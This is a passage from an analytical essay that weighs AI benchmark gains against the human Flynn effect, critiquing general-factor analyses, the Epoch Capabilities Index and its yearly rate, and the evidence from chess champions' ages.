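A simpler analysis in the thesis says more about the role of size. Kearns predicted each subtask score from parameter count alone, then correlated what was left over. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The standard formula for a correlation with a third variable held constant shows what this means. For two subtasks that correlate equally strongly with size, it is

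remaining correlation = (correlation − correlation with size²) ÷ (1 − correlation with size²)

If two subtasks correlate at 0.64 with each other and each correlates at 0.55 with the logarithm of size, their correlation after controlling for size is (0.64 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30), or about 0.48. Size accounts for 0.30 of the 0.64, a little under half.

Parameter count probably understates the effect of scale because it ignores the amount of training text. Llama 3 8B was trained on so much more text than Llama 2 70B that it used nearly as much compute, despite being much smaller. Even so, the factors seem to reflect more than scale. When Kearns left out one subtask at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it, the average squared error was 3.56 using size alone and 1.16 using his capability estimates. The first few ordinary principal components did about as well as his estimates, with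 an error of 1.47, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A factor driven by scale supports calling yearly gains general, at least if "general" means that the gains extend to many kinds of task. Developers keep increasing compute, and more compute raises scores on most benchmarks, which is a good reason to expect such gains. Better nutrition and longer schooling may have contributed to the Flynn effect, but psychologists know of no comparable quantity for human generations that raises every test score and that they could measure in both 1950 and 2000.

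The idea predicts gains precisely for AI models with known compute. Suppose that among models of the same year, ten times the compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a correct answer on benchmark A and 0.4 on benchmark B. If next year's models use ten times as much compute, scale alone should produce gains of 0.8 on A and 0.4 on B. A gain of 1.6 on B would mean 1.2 came from something else, such as practice or a new training method.

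If "general" means that a single underlying ability rose, scale is much weaker evidence. A larger model may do better on law questions because it stores more facts, and on arithmetic because it can carry out more steps. The two scores would then rise together even though the skills share only a cause. Scale also doesn't explain gains that come from other changes. Training a model to reason step by step may improve its mathematics far more than its knowledge of law, and a factor that mostly reflects differences in model size cannot predict how much more.

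### Four periods and 22 models

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, comes closest to a cohort study of AI models. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, mostly from developers' reports. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on newer ones, so only 246 of the 546 possible scores are present. The comparison between periods uses only MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval (a set of programming problems), and just 22 models have scores on all four.

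| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Second eigenvalue, as printed | Second eigenvalue, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

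Krakauer concludes that the general factor peaked while developers were building larger models in much the same way. He thinks it weakened as they began to specialise, particularly in models that reason at length before answering.

The printed second eigenvalues cannot be right. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance a component captures, and the eigenvalues for four standardised benchmarks must add up to 4. In the earliest period, the first component captures 79% of the variance, or 3.16. That leaves 0.84 for all the others, so the second eigenvalue cannot be 1.24. In the last period, the first component captures 64%, which leaves 1.44, but the table gives 1.88. All four values are too large by a factor of n ÷ (n − 1), where n is the number of models. The calculation probably divides by n when standardising the scores and by n − 1 when computing their variance.

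Rescaling makes all four consistent with the shares. The values for the two middle periods then match the paper's appendix. The error doesn't change the shares, but it affects one of Krakauer's arguments, which uses the common rule of thumb that an eigenvalue above 1 suggests a real factor. He reports that the second eigenvalue is above 1 in the earliest and latest periods, but after rescaling it is above 1 only in the latest.

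Small samples are a more serious problem. Three models can differ from their average in only two independent ways, so there are only two components, and the larger must account for at least half of the variance. If the scores on the four benchmarks were unrelated random numbers from a normal distribution, the first component would account for about 72% of the variance on average with three models and about 60% with four. The observed shares of 79% and 64% are only slightly higher. The rise from the earliest period and the fall to the latest one are therefore almost no evidence about whether the general factor changed. That leaves the comparison between the periods with eight and seven models.

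### From 92% to 80%

In the paper's appendix, Krakauer tested these two periods with parallel analysis. He shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which preserves the scores but destroys the correlations, and recorded how large the eigenvalues became by chance. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled data explained at least 64% of the variance in one shuffle in twenty. The real first components clearly exceeded the chance level in both periods, so a general factor existed in each. The second components fell far below their chance level. In April to September 2024, for example, the second eigenvalue was 0.42, and the threshold was 1.51. He could not run the test on the last period because it had too few models, and he describes the second factor there as only suggestive.

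The test compares each period's correlation with zero, but it does not compare the periods with each other. By a rough calculation, a single correlation of 0.90 across eight models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 across seven models has an interval of about −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging the six correlations between four benchmarks reduces the uncertainty only a little, because they all come from the same few models, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

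Even if the fall is real, it may reflect shared progress over time rather than specialisation. When Krakauer adds GPQA as a fifth benchmark, the general factor's share falls from 92% to 77%. He argues that shared progress cannot explain this because scores change little within a six-month period. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, and by his own estimate MATH scores rose by 34 points a year. A model from March 2024 benefited from an extra year of progress on every benchmark compared with one from March 2023. This strengthens the correlations between benchmarks more in the earlier period than in the later one.

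The earlier models also differed more in overall level. They included Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model with complete scores, while the later models averaged 80% on the five benchmarks and were closer to the ceiling. Correlations weaken when models differ less in general capability. If the standard deviation of general capability fell by 45%, that alone would lower a correlation from 0.90 to 0.73.

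Unequal practice could also weaken the correlations between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed much better when all their models received the same preparation, so weaker correlations may mean that developers had begun to prepare for different tests.

### Why pooling years inflates correlations

Krakauer also analysed all the models together, and the first component then accounted for 93% of the variance on four benchmarks and 90% on five. Such figures combine two kinds of variation. If every period has the same number of models,

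overall covariance = average covariance within periods + covariance of the period averages

An analyst who pools models from several years can find a strong general factor even if a model that beats its contemporaries on one benchmark is no more likely to beat them on another. Suppose that scores on two benchmarks are unrelated among models of the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points each, and that the average on both rises from 40 to 60 to 80 over three years. The yearly averages then have a variance of 267 on each benchmark and a covariance (a measure of how much two scores vary together) of 267. Variation within years adds 25 to each variance and nothing to the covariance, so the correlation across all the models is 267 ÷ 292, or 0.91.

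The covariance between years comes entirely from the gains the analyst wants to explain. It shows that both averages rose, but not that one ability raised them. Pooling generations in a human study would create the same false impression, since vocabulary and matrices scores would correlate more strongly just because both had risen.

Krakauer tries to remove this problem by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. Release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. With this trend removed, scores still correlate positively for every pair of benchmarks, at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%. This is better evidence of a general factor than the pooled figure, and parallel analysis supports it.

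However, a straight line removes only steady progress. If scores rose quickly in some months and slowly in others, models released at about the same time would still lie above or below the line together on every benchmark. Differences in model size also remain, and Krakauer has parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, too few to separate the effect of size as Kearns did.

He thinks the 77% describes the field today, partly because it matches the figure for April to September 2024. But the calculation covers 19 models, and seven of them date from the period when he believes the factor peaked, so the match is weak evidence that the factor has since declined.

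### Trade-offs that arithmetic produces

Krakauer also argues for specialisation by removing the first component and correlating what is left. On the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that a model's strength in one skill comes partly at the expense of another, and that the general factor hides these trade-offs.

Most of the negative correlations would appear without any trade-off. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average standardised score. Each model's five remainders then add up to about zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark must be offset by negative remainders on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, which is almost exactly the observed −0.24.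 With four benchmarks, the same calculation gives −0.33, so it is unsurprising that four of the six pairs stay negative in both middle periods.

The positive correlations are more informative, because they go against this arithmetic. MATH and GPQA still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Krakauer interprets these pairs as reasoning and routine execution. The pairs may also reflect difficulty, since one ability can look like two when some benchmarks are near their ceiling. Suppose a single ability rises in equal steps, and scores on an easy benchmark go from 73 to 88, 95 and 98 while scores on a hard one go from 5 to 12, 27 and 50. The early gains are mostly on the easy benchmark and the later gains mostly on the hard one. An item response model with one ability produces exactly these scores, but an analysis of the raw scores would find a second component. Kearns's results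 also depended heavily on whether he converted scores to log-odds.

Krakauer uses the term "great rotation" for a change in the weights that make up the general factor. He added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the first component at each step. On five benchmarks, adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 turned the component by 6.4 degrees, against 1 to 3 degrees at most other steps. This is still a small turn, since the old and new weights have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical proportions. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns the component by 5.6 degrees, and removing GPT-4 turns it by 3.4. One unusual model in a sample of 19 can therefore produce the rotation without any lasting change in the factor.

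He also reports that HumanEval's weight fell to 0.20, but that figure comes from a different battery of six benchmarks and nine models, so the drop reflects which tests and models he included as well as when the models came out. On the four-benchmark battery, adding a new model never rotated the component by more than 0.57 degrees, although each step reused nearly all the models from the previous one.

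### A sample that could answer the question

A fall in the first component's share, even if well established, would not show that yearly gains had become less general, just as weaker correlations in Austria do not establish the average level of *g*. An analyst who wanted to know whether the gains follow the general factor would have to estimate each benchmark's loading from models of the same period, then test for measurement invariance across periods.

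Models pooled across release dates cannot supply those loadings. In Krakauer's data, GSM8K scores correlate at about 0.69 with release date and GPQA scores at about 0.85, while the pooled first component weights the two benchmarks almost equally. It would be circular to treat this as evidence that the gains are roughly in line with the general factor, because much of the pooled factor consists of the gains themselves.

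A proper test needs many more models. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.90 from one of 0.73, an analyst would need about 56 independent models in each period. Comparing intercepts also requires precise averages. The standard error of a benchmark's gain is about half a standard deviation with eight models in one period and seven in the other, and falls to 0.14 standard deviations with 100 in each.

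Statistical models of individual questions need even larger samples. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that these models estimate at least one parameter per question, and that benchmarks have so many questions that the parameters would outnumber the AI models in existence. He therefore analysed average scores on whole benchmarks, using 3,792 AI models from the first version of Hugging Face's leaderboard and 1,543 from the second.

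These samples appear large enough, but the two versions have no benchmark in common, so they cannot serve as two cohorts on the same battery. Many entries are also closely related models. Counting twenty slightly altered copies of one Llama model as twenty independent cases would make the results look far more precise than they are, which is why Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their original sample.

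Kearns's data avoid the first of these problems because all 4,395 models took the same 19 subtasks. He analysed the models together, but an analyst could group them by the release date of the base model, keep one version from each family and size, and test whether the loadings and intercepts stay equal across groups. Adding training compute to the statistical model would show how much of the gain on each subtask is explained by scale. Because the models' parameters are public, evaluators could also run older models on newer benchmarks and give every model the same practice first.

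Such a study would cover only open models, because frontier developers release far fewer. Krakauer's list of major releases has 39 in almost seven years, from seven organisations. An analyst who wanted 56 independent models in each period would have to make each period several years long, and the yearly gains would again inflate the correlations.

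## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its yearly rate

There are too few frontier models for a clean comparison between one period and the next, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a widely quoted yearly rate of improvement. The index combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, compares it to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks.

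### From benchmark scores to one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%. This is the item response equation, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

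A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, much as the children who took both the WISC and the WISC-R linked those two tests. If these models do much worse on benchmark B than on benchmark A, B gets a higher difficulty. A model tested only on harder benchmarks can then be compared with one tested only on easier ones. The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing.

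Benchmark scores do not determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These choices are conventions, like the IQ scale's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15. The two models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in the original units, so one original unit equals about 24 points on the index.

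The index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI. Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as 0 and the best score attainable, given known errors in the questions, counts as 1. On a test with four options per question and no known errors, 62.5% correct becomes 0.5. Epoch AI drops models released before 2023 and models with fewer than four scores. If a model has several settings for how long it reasons, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark. This rule may slightly favour newer models, which often have more settings. With five equally good settings and a standard error of 2 percentage points on each score, the best of the five scores is on average 2.3 points too high.

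### Fourteen or fifteen points a year

The table gives some of the values that Epoch AI lists for models that were the best of their type when they came out.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed by convention |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by convention |
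| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, the record rose by 12.5 points in ten months, or about 15 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* expresses the same change as a 90% acceleration. A later analysis by Epoch AI starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and finds a rate of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models. The best non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year. The estimates of 14 and 15 are compatible, since they come from different starting dates and editions of the data.

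These rates track the most capable models at each point in time, whereas the Flynn effect's three IQ points a decade is a gain in the average person's score. A single unusually good model can therefore raise the frontier even if the typical model hasn't changed.

Because the program fits everything jointly, new data can also change the scores of old models. In the edition with data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the later edition they scored 153.1 and 153.3, reversing their order. Revisions of this size matter when comparing two models with similar scores, but they have very little effect on the rise of more than 30 points since 2023.

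### Why the rate depends on measurement invariance

Multiplying out the formula shows its connection to the factor model for IQ subtests:

α × (C − D) = −αD + αC

The slope α is the loading, and −αD is the intercept. Each benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for GPT-4 as for Claude Fable 5. The index therefore assumes scalar invariance between generations of models, the condition that failed for most of the IQ batteries.

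Sühr and colleagues argue against assuming invariance even between two language models, because developers fine-tune their models to different degrees and on different data. A model with extra training on legal questions will do better on them than another model with the same general ability. They object to treating benchmarks as measurements of a trait, but accept that a benchmark can still rank models usefully.

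On the scale of log-odds, which makes the formula a straight line, the gain from one generation to the next is

gain on a benchmark = α × (rise in C + fall in D)

The program does not allow for a fall in D, so it attributes shared gains to capability. Suppose practice makes every benchmark in the index 0.3 units easier for new models. The predicted scores will still match the actual ones if the program estimates the new models' capability 0.3 units too high. That error is about 7 points on the published scale, or half a year of progress at the recent rate, and it would not show up in the residuals. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that the index then overstates what their models can do.

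### A rise in mathematics alone

If practice or progress affects only some benchmarks, the scores contain evidence of it. For example, suppose two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in writing, each have D = 0 and α = 1. An old model scores 50% on both, so its capability is 0. A new model scores 88% in mathematics and 50% in writing.

The two benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, so the formula must predict the same score on both. The least-squares choice is the average of 88 and 50, which is 69%. The new model's capability is therefore

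C = ln(0.69 ÷ 0.31) = 0.80

| Benchmark | Old model | New model | Prediction for the new model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 88% | 69% | +19 |
| Writing | 50% | 50% | 69% | −19 |

A rise of 0.80 would be about 19 points on the published index, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, even though the new model writes no better than the old one. This is visible in the residuals but not in the capability score alone. A positive residual of 19 points in mathematics and a negative one in writing mean that no single rise in capability produced both results. One such pair could be due to chance or to something peculiar to one developer's model. If newer models generally had positive residuals in mathematics and negative ones in writing, the relationship between the benchmarks would have changed over time.

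In practice the program also estimates the slopes, which can hide part of the drift. With only the two models above, it could make every prediction exact by giving mathematics a slope of 2, writing a slope of 0 and the new model a capability of 1. Writing would then look like a benchmark that fails to measure capability, when in fact capability in writing did not rise.

Having more models in each generation limits this but does not prevent it. Suppose three old models score 27%, 50% and 73% on both benchmarks, and three new ones score 73%, 88% and 95% in mathematics but still 27%, 50% and 73% in writing. Within each generation, the two benchmarks have equal slopes. But if an analyst fits the log-odds of all six models together by least squares, writing gets only half the slope of mathematics. The fit predicts writing scores of 40% for the middle old model and 60% for the middle new one, but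 both actually scored 50%. For these two models, the residuals are 10 points in writing, down from 19, and 2 to 5 points in mathematics. The gains between generations have influenced the slopes, which should have come only from differences between models of the same generation.

### Correlations, components and residuals

Real benchmarks agree with each other much better than this. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks with at least five models in common and found a median of 0.73. Its summary gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Its description of the analysis swaps these two figures, presumably by mistake.) The small gap suggests that models good at one kind of task tend to be good at others.

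Epoch AI points out that much of the agreement may come from the models' wide range of release dates. One of the benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Krakauer's pooled factor had the same weakness.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. It covers benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its listed weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30. The second had positive weights for agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights for video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics problems. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest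 on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

The second component was only borderline significant against random data. The analysis also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably made the models' profiles look more regular than they are. But the pattern fits what Ho and colleagues found when they examined the index's residuals instead. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things.

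Epoch AI's analysis of components leaves two explanations for the large first component, which it calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the contingent world, there are many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but they would differ if developers stopped collecting training material for one field, such as advanced mathematics. Scores in that field would keep rising in the deep world and stall in the contingent one. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

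A gain of 14 points a year could come from improvement in a single ability or from dozens of separate investments, and most real cases probably lie between the two. If the gain comes from separate investments, the rate is still a fair summary of the benchmarks in the index, but it is a poor guide to a skill that nobody is paying to improve.

A Bayesian version of the index gives each model four abilities instead of one. Judging by the benchmarks that depend most on each, these are roughly fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. This version predicts left-out scores better than its one-ability counterpart, which is evidence against using a single number. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs disagreed about the four abilities until the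 researchers added assumptions. One assumption favours solutions in which each new release in a model family improves on the last. That is reasonable for estimating missing scores, but it makes the results unsuitable for testing whether all four abilities rose. Nobody had run the frontier models on the older question-answering tests that define the fourth ability, so their values for it come from the assumptions.

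### Equal steps on the scale

A yearly rate also requires the steps on the scale to be equal in size. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) disputes this. It mainly argues that the intervals come from the logistic curve rather than the data. Under the logistic formula with a slope of 1, raising a benchmark score from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability, and raising it from 50% to 88% takes two. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, the second rise would take only 1.65 times as much capability as the first. The essay notes that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve, with R² values of 0.868 and 0.864.

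This objection has limited force against the overall trend. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, and even according to the essay, other reasonable curves would leave the broad picture much the same. The choice of curve matters more when comparing the sizes of individual steps. In the original fit, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the earlier step had impressed many people more. Ho and colleagues suggested that the early data were too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that step less noticeable. The essay's explanation is that the intervals never measured impressiveness.

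A more serious problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models they measure, because people design new ones to distinguish between the models of the day. The 2024 acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, but also with many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the index began to give more weight to the skills that developers were improving fastest, its rate would rise even if no skill was improving faster than before.

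An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that reasoning improves by 20 points a year throughout and all other skills by 5. If reasoning makes up a fifth of the index before 2024 and two-thirds afterwards, the index rises by 8 points a year at first and then by 15. These match the rates that Epoch AI reports, even though neither reasoning nor the other skills have started improving faster. The WAIS-5 posed the same problem on a smaller scale, because it changed the mix of subtests as well as the norms.

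The essay reports that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. A shift towards the strengths of newer models would produce this difference. The essay acknowledges that the difference would also appear if the new benchmarks simply separated models better and the formula handled this correctly. Older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes because most of the models tested on them score near the maximum. The slopes therefore make the explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

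Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares the index with three other measures: an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, an index from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, and the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the later part. The general index, the mathematics index and the logarithm of the time horizon all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The WeirdML index did not, and a single straight line fitted it best.

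Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. The y-axis essay points out that WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its mix of skills could not shift as the index's could. METR's suite, by contrast, combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and the essay suggests that this may have produced a similar bend in the time horizon. The three accelerating measures are therefore not fully independent evidence of acceleration, although it would take some coincidence for changes in test composition to explain them all.

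Even if the acceleration is real, it may not be general. The three measures that showed it mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to verify. That would match the invented example, in which mathematics scores rose and writing scores did not.

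### Fit to other scores

The strongest defence of the index is that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well. Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71 between predicted and actual scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The program seems to have estimated the capabilities from these same scores, so the R² values measure how well the formula fits the data, which is easier than predicting scores left out of the fit.

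The comparison with METR's time horizons is a better test. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 benchmarks with enough data for the same analysis. The index therefore captures something beyond the benchmarks it was built from, which did not then include METR's results.

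This correlation is limited support for the yearly rate because both series rose steeply over the same years, and any two rising series correlate strongly. A high correlation among models released within a few months of each other would be stronger evidence. METR's time horizons are also now one of the index's 59 benchmarks, so future agreement between the two will no longer be an independent check.

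Predictive success does not establish invariance. Like an IQ test, the index can rank this year's models accurately and still be misleading about how much models have improved since last year.

### A test that would settle more

An invariance test of the index would let each benchmark's difficulty and slope differ between two periods:

expected score = σ(α in that period × (C − D in that period))

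It would need benchmarks on which both older and newer models score well above chance and well below the maximum, which favours periods close together. Ideally someone would run every model on every benchmark with the same harness, and would include only one model from each closely related family. The analysis would then have three steps:

1. Fit each period separately, with its own difficulties and slopes.
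2. Require each benchmark's slope to be the same in both periods, apart from one common change of unit.
3. Require the difficulties to be the same as well, apart from one common shift.

With ten benchmarks, the second step adds nine constraints and the third adds another nine. If the fit becomes much worse at the second step, some benchmarks have become better or worse measures of the common ability. If it becomes much worse only at the third, as it would for the six invented models, the benchmarks still rank models in the same way, but a single rise in capability cannot explain the gains. To judge whether the fit is much worse, the analyst could simulate scores from the fit with equal parameters, leaving the same gaps in the data, and see how often chance alone worsens the fit that much.

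A second version would test predictions. The analyst would estimate difficulties and slopes from the older models only, then use each newer model's scores on half the benchmarks to estimate its capability and predict its scores on the other half. In the example with one old and one new model, the new model's 88% in mathematics implies a capability of 2, which predicts 88% in writing. Its actual writing score is 50%, so the prediction is off by 38 points, twice the residual from the joint fit. If invariance holds, predictions for newer models should be about as accurate as predictions for older models left out of the estimation, with no consistent error on any one benchmark.

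Existing data would allow a cruder check. Ho and colleagues published their code, so anyone could average each benchmark's residuals by the year the models were released. Their data had about 35 scores per benchmark. If half came from each period and the residuals had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between periods would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, so only a drift of roughly 7 points or more would stand out from the noise. Few benchmarks have so even a split, because those from before 2023 have scores mostly from old models and the hardest have scores mostly from new ones.

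If the index failed this test, it would still have some use, but its yearly rate would depend on which benchmarks the analyst treated as stable, just as the rate of gain on an IQ battery depends on the choice of anchors. A pass would rule out uneven drift large enough to detect, but not practice that had made every benchmark easier in proportion to its slope. Only preparing old and new models equally could reveal this effect.

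None of the analyses described here runs such a test. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fits trends to finished index values, which are calculated on the assumption that each benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for all models. The *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* essay compares the slopes of older and newer benchmarks, not the slopes of the same benchmark among older and newer models. It mentions refitting the index on only earlier or only later benchmarks, but its author did not do this, partly because the acceleration might not show up in so little data even if it had happened.

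## Signs of ability outside the tests

A rise in general ability should also improve work outside tests, where familiarity with a test's format cannot help. Psychologists have therefore looked for signs of the Flynn effect in science, games and classrooms, and similar evidence now exists for AI in software and research. This evidence is hard to interpret because achievement also depends on factors such as money, training and the number of people who try.

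### The renaissance that Flynn expected

In 1987 Flynn argued that gains as large as those he had found should have produced a cultural renaissance. Howard (2001), in *Searching the real world for signs of rising population intelligence*, lists the signs Flynn thought were missing: a surge in scientific and artistic work, more gifted children, and teachers who found their pupils brilliant. Flynn had searched newspapers for reports of more genius or discovery. He also pointed to falling patent numbers in France and the Netherlands and to lower scores on the SAT, the American university admission test.

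He expected so much because raising the average of a normal curve greatly increases the share of people at the top. Dutch young men gained about 20 IQ points in a generation. On the older generation's norms, 2.3% of people score above 130 and about one in 2,300 scores above 150. If everyone gains 20 points, 25% score above 130, which is 11 times as many, and 2.3% score above 150, which is more than 50 times as many.

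This calculation assumes equal gains at every level. In Norway, much of the early rise came from the disappearance of very low scores, which adds few people at the top. Howard also objects that IQ matters for scientific work mainly up to about 120, and that above that, motivation, creativity and opportunity count for more. But a uniform gain of 20 points would still raise the share of people above 120 from 9% to 50%, so the pool of possible scientists should have grown greatly.

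The absence of a renaissance is therefore good evidence against reading the largest gains literally, but weak evidence against a small rise in *g*. A rise of 3 points would increase the share of people with IQs above 130 from 2.3% to 3.6%, and a change in research funding could easily hide the effect.

### Younger chess champions

In *Preliminary real-world evidence that average human intelligence really is rising*, Howard (1999) looked for rising intelligence in chess. He thought it the best place to look because the game stays the same, people of all ages compete, and ratings measure their results. He reported that the median age of the top 50 players fell from 38 in the 1970s to 29 in 1995. The median age of the team that won the Chess Olympiad was 40 in 1970 (the Soviet Union) and 22.5 in 1998 (Russia). Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster at 15 in the late 1950s, and nobody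 beat his record until 1991. By the end of 1999, the record was 13 years and 10 months.

Howard thought top chess players were becoming younger because each generation of young players was more intelligent than the last. He rejected the alternative that countries had become better at finding talent, because the Soviet Union had promoted chess since the 1920s but its top players did not become younger until after 1970.

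Gobet, Campitelli and Waters, in *Rise of Human Intelligence* (2002), also objected to Howard's explanation because IQ scores had risen steadily for decades, and a gradual rise in intelligence does not explain a sudden change in chess. They knew of no study in which stronger adult players outscored weaker ones on a psychometric test. Waters and colleagues found that British masters and grandmasters did no better than less skilled amateurs on a task of visual memory and spatial ability.

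Chess had also changed in other ways that may have helped young players. The new age records began shortly after computer databases of games became widely available, and young players may have adapted to them faster. The four players who broke the record between 1991 and 1997 had learned the game at 4 or 7, whereas sixty of the best players in history had started at 10.5 on average. One large database holds 53 times as many tournaments from the 1990s as from the first decade of the twentieth century. Organisers had also shortened thinking times, which favours younger players.

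The number of players matters too. About 600 people had an international rating of at least 2200 in 1971, compared with about 18,000 in 2001. If talent is normally distributed, the best of 600 people chosen at random is expected to be about 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 18,000 about 4.0. A larger pool can therefore produce a more talented champion, or a younger grandmaster, even if the average person is no more talented.

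Howard (2005), in *Objective evidence of rising population ability*, replied with all the international rating lists and some data going back to 1880. The age effect did not appear before 1970 and was strongest among the very best players. He found no sign that top players were practising more, and their ratings still peaked at around 35. He concluded from this that changes in the chess environment were an unlikely cause and that the pool of natural talent had improved. But the pool could have improved because more talented children took up chess, and practice with a database may teach more per hour than practice with a book.

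Ratings are also hard to compare across generations. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* describes how the effects of age, birth cohort and period become hard to separate. For instance, new study materials may help young players improve faster than their ratings rise, so that they take rating points from older opponents. Even so, the best players probably did become stronger. According to ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, computer analysis of individual moves suggests that a rating of 2700 means about the same today as in 1971. Fischer's rating peaked at 2785 in 1972 and Magnus Carlsen's at 2882 in 2014. Under the standard rating formula, Carlsen at his peak would be expected to score about 64% against Fischer at his. The gain in skill is real but specific to chess, and ChessBase credits computers with part of it.

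### Other games, laboratories and classrooms

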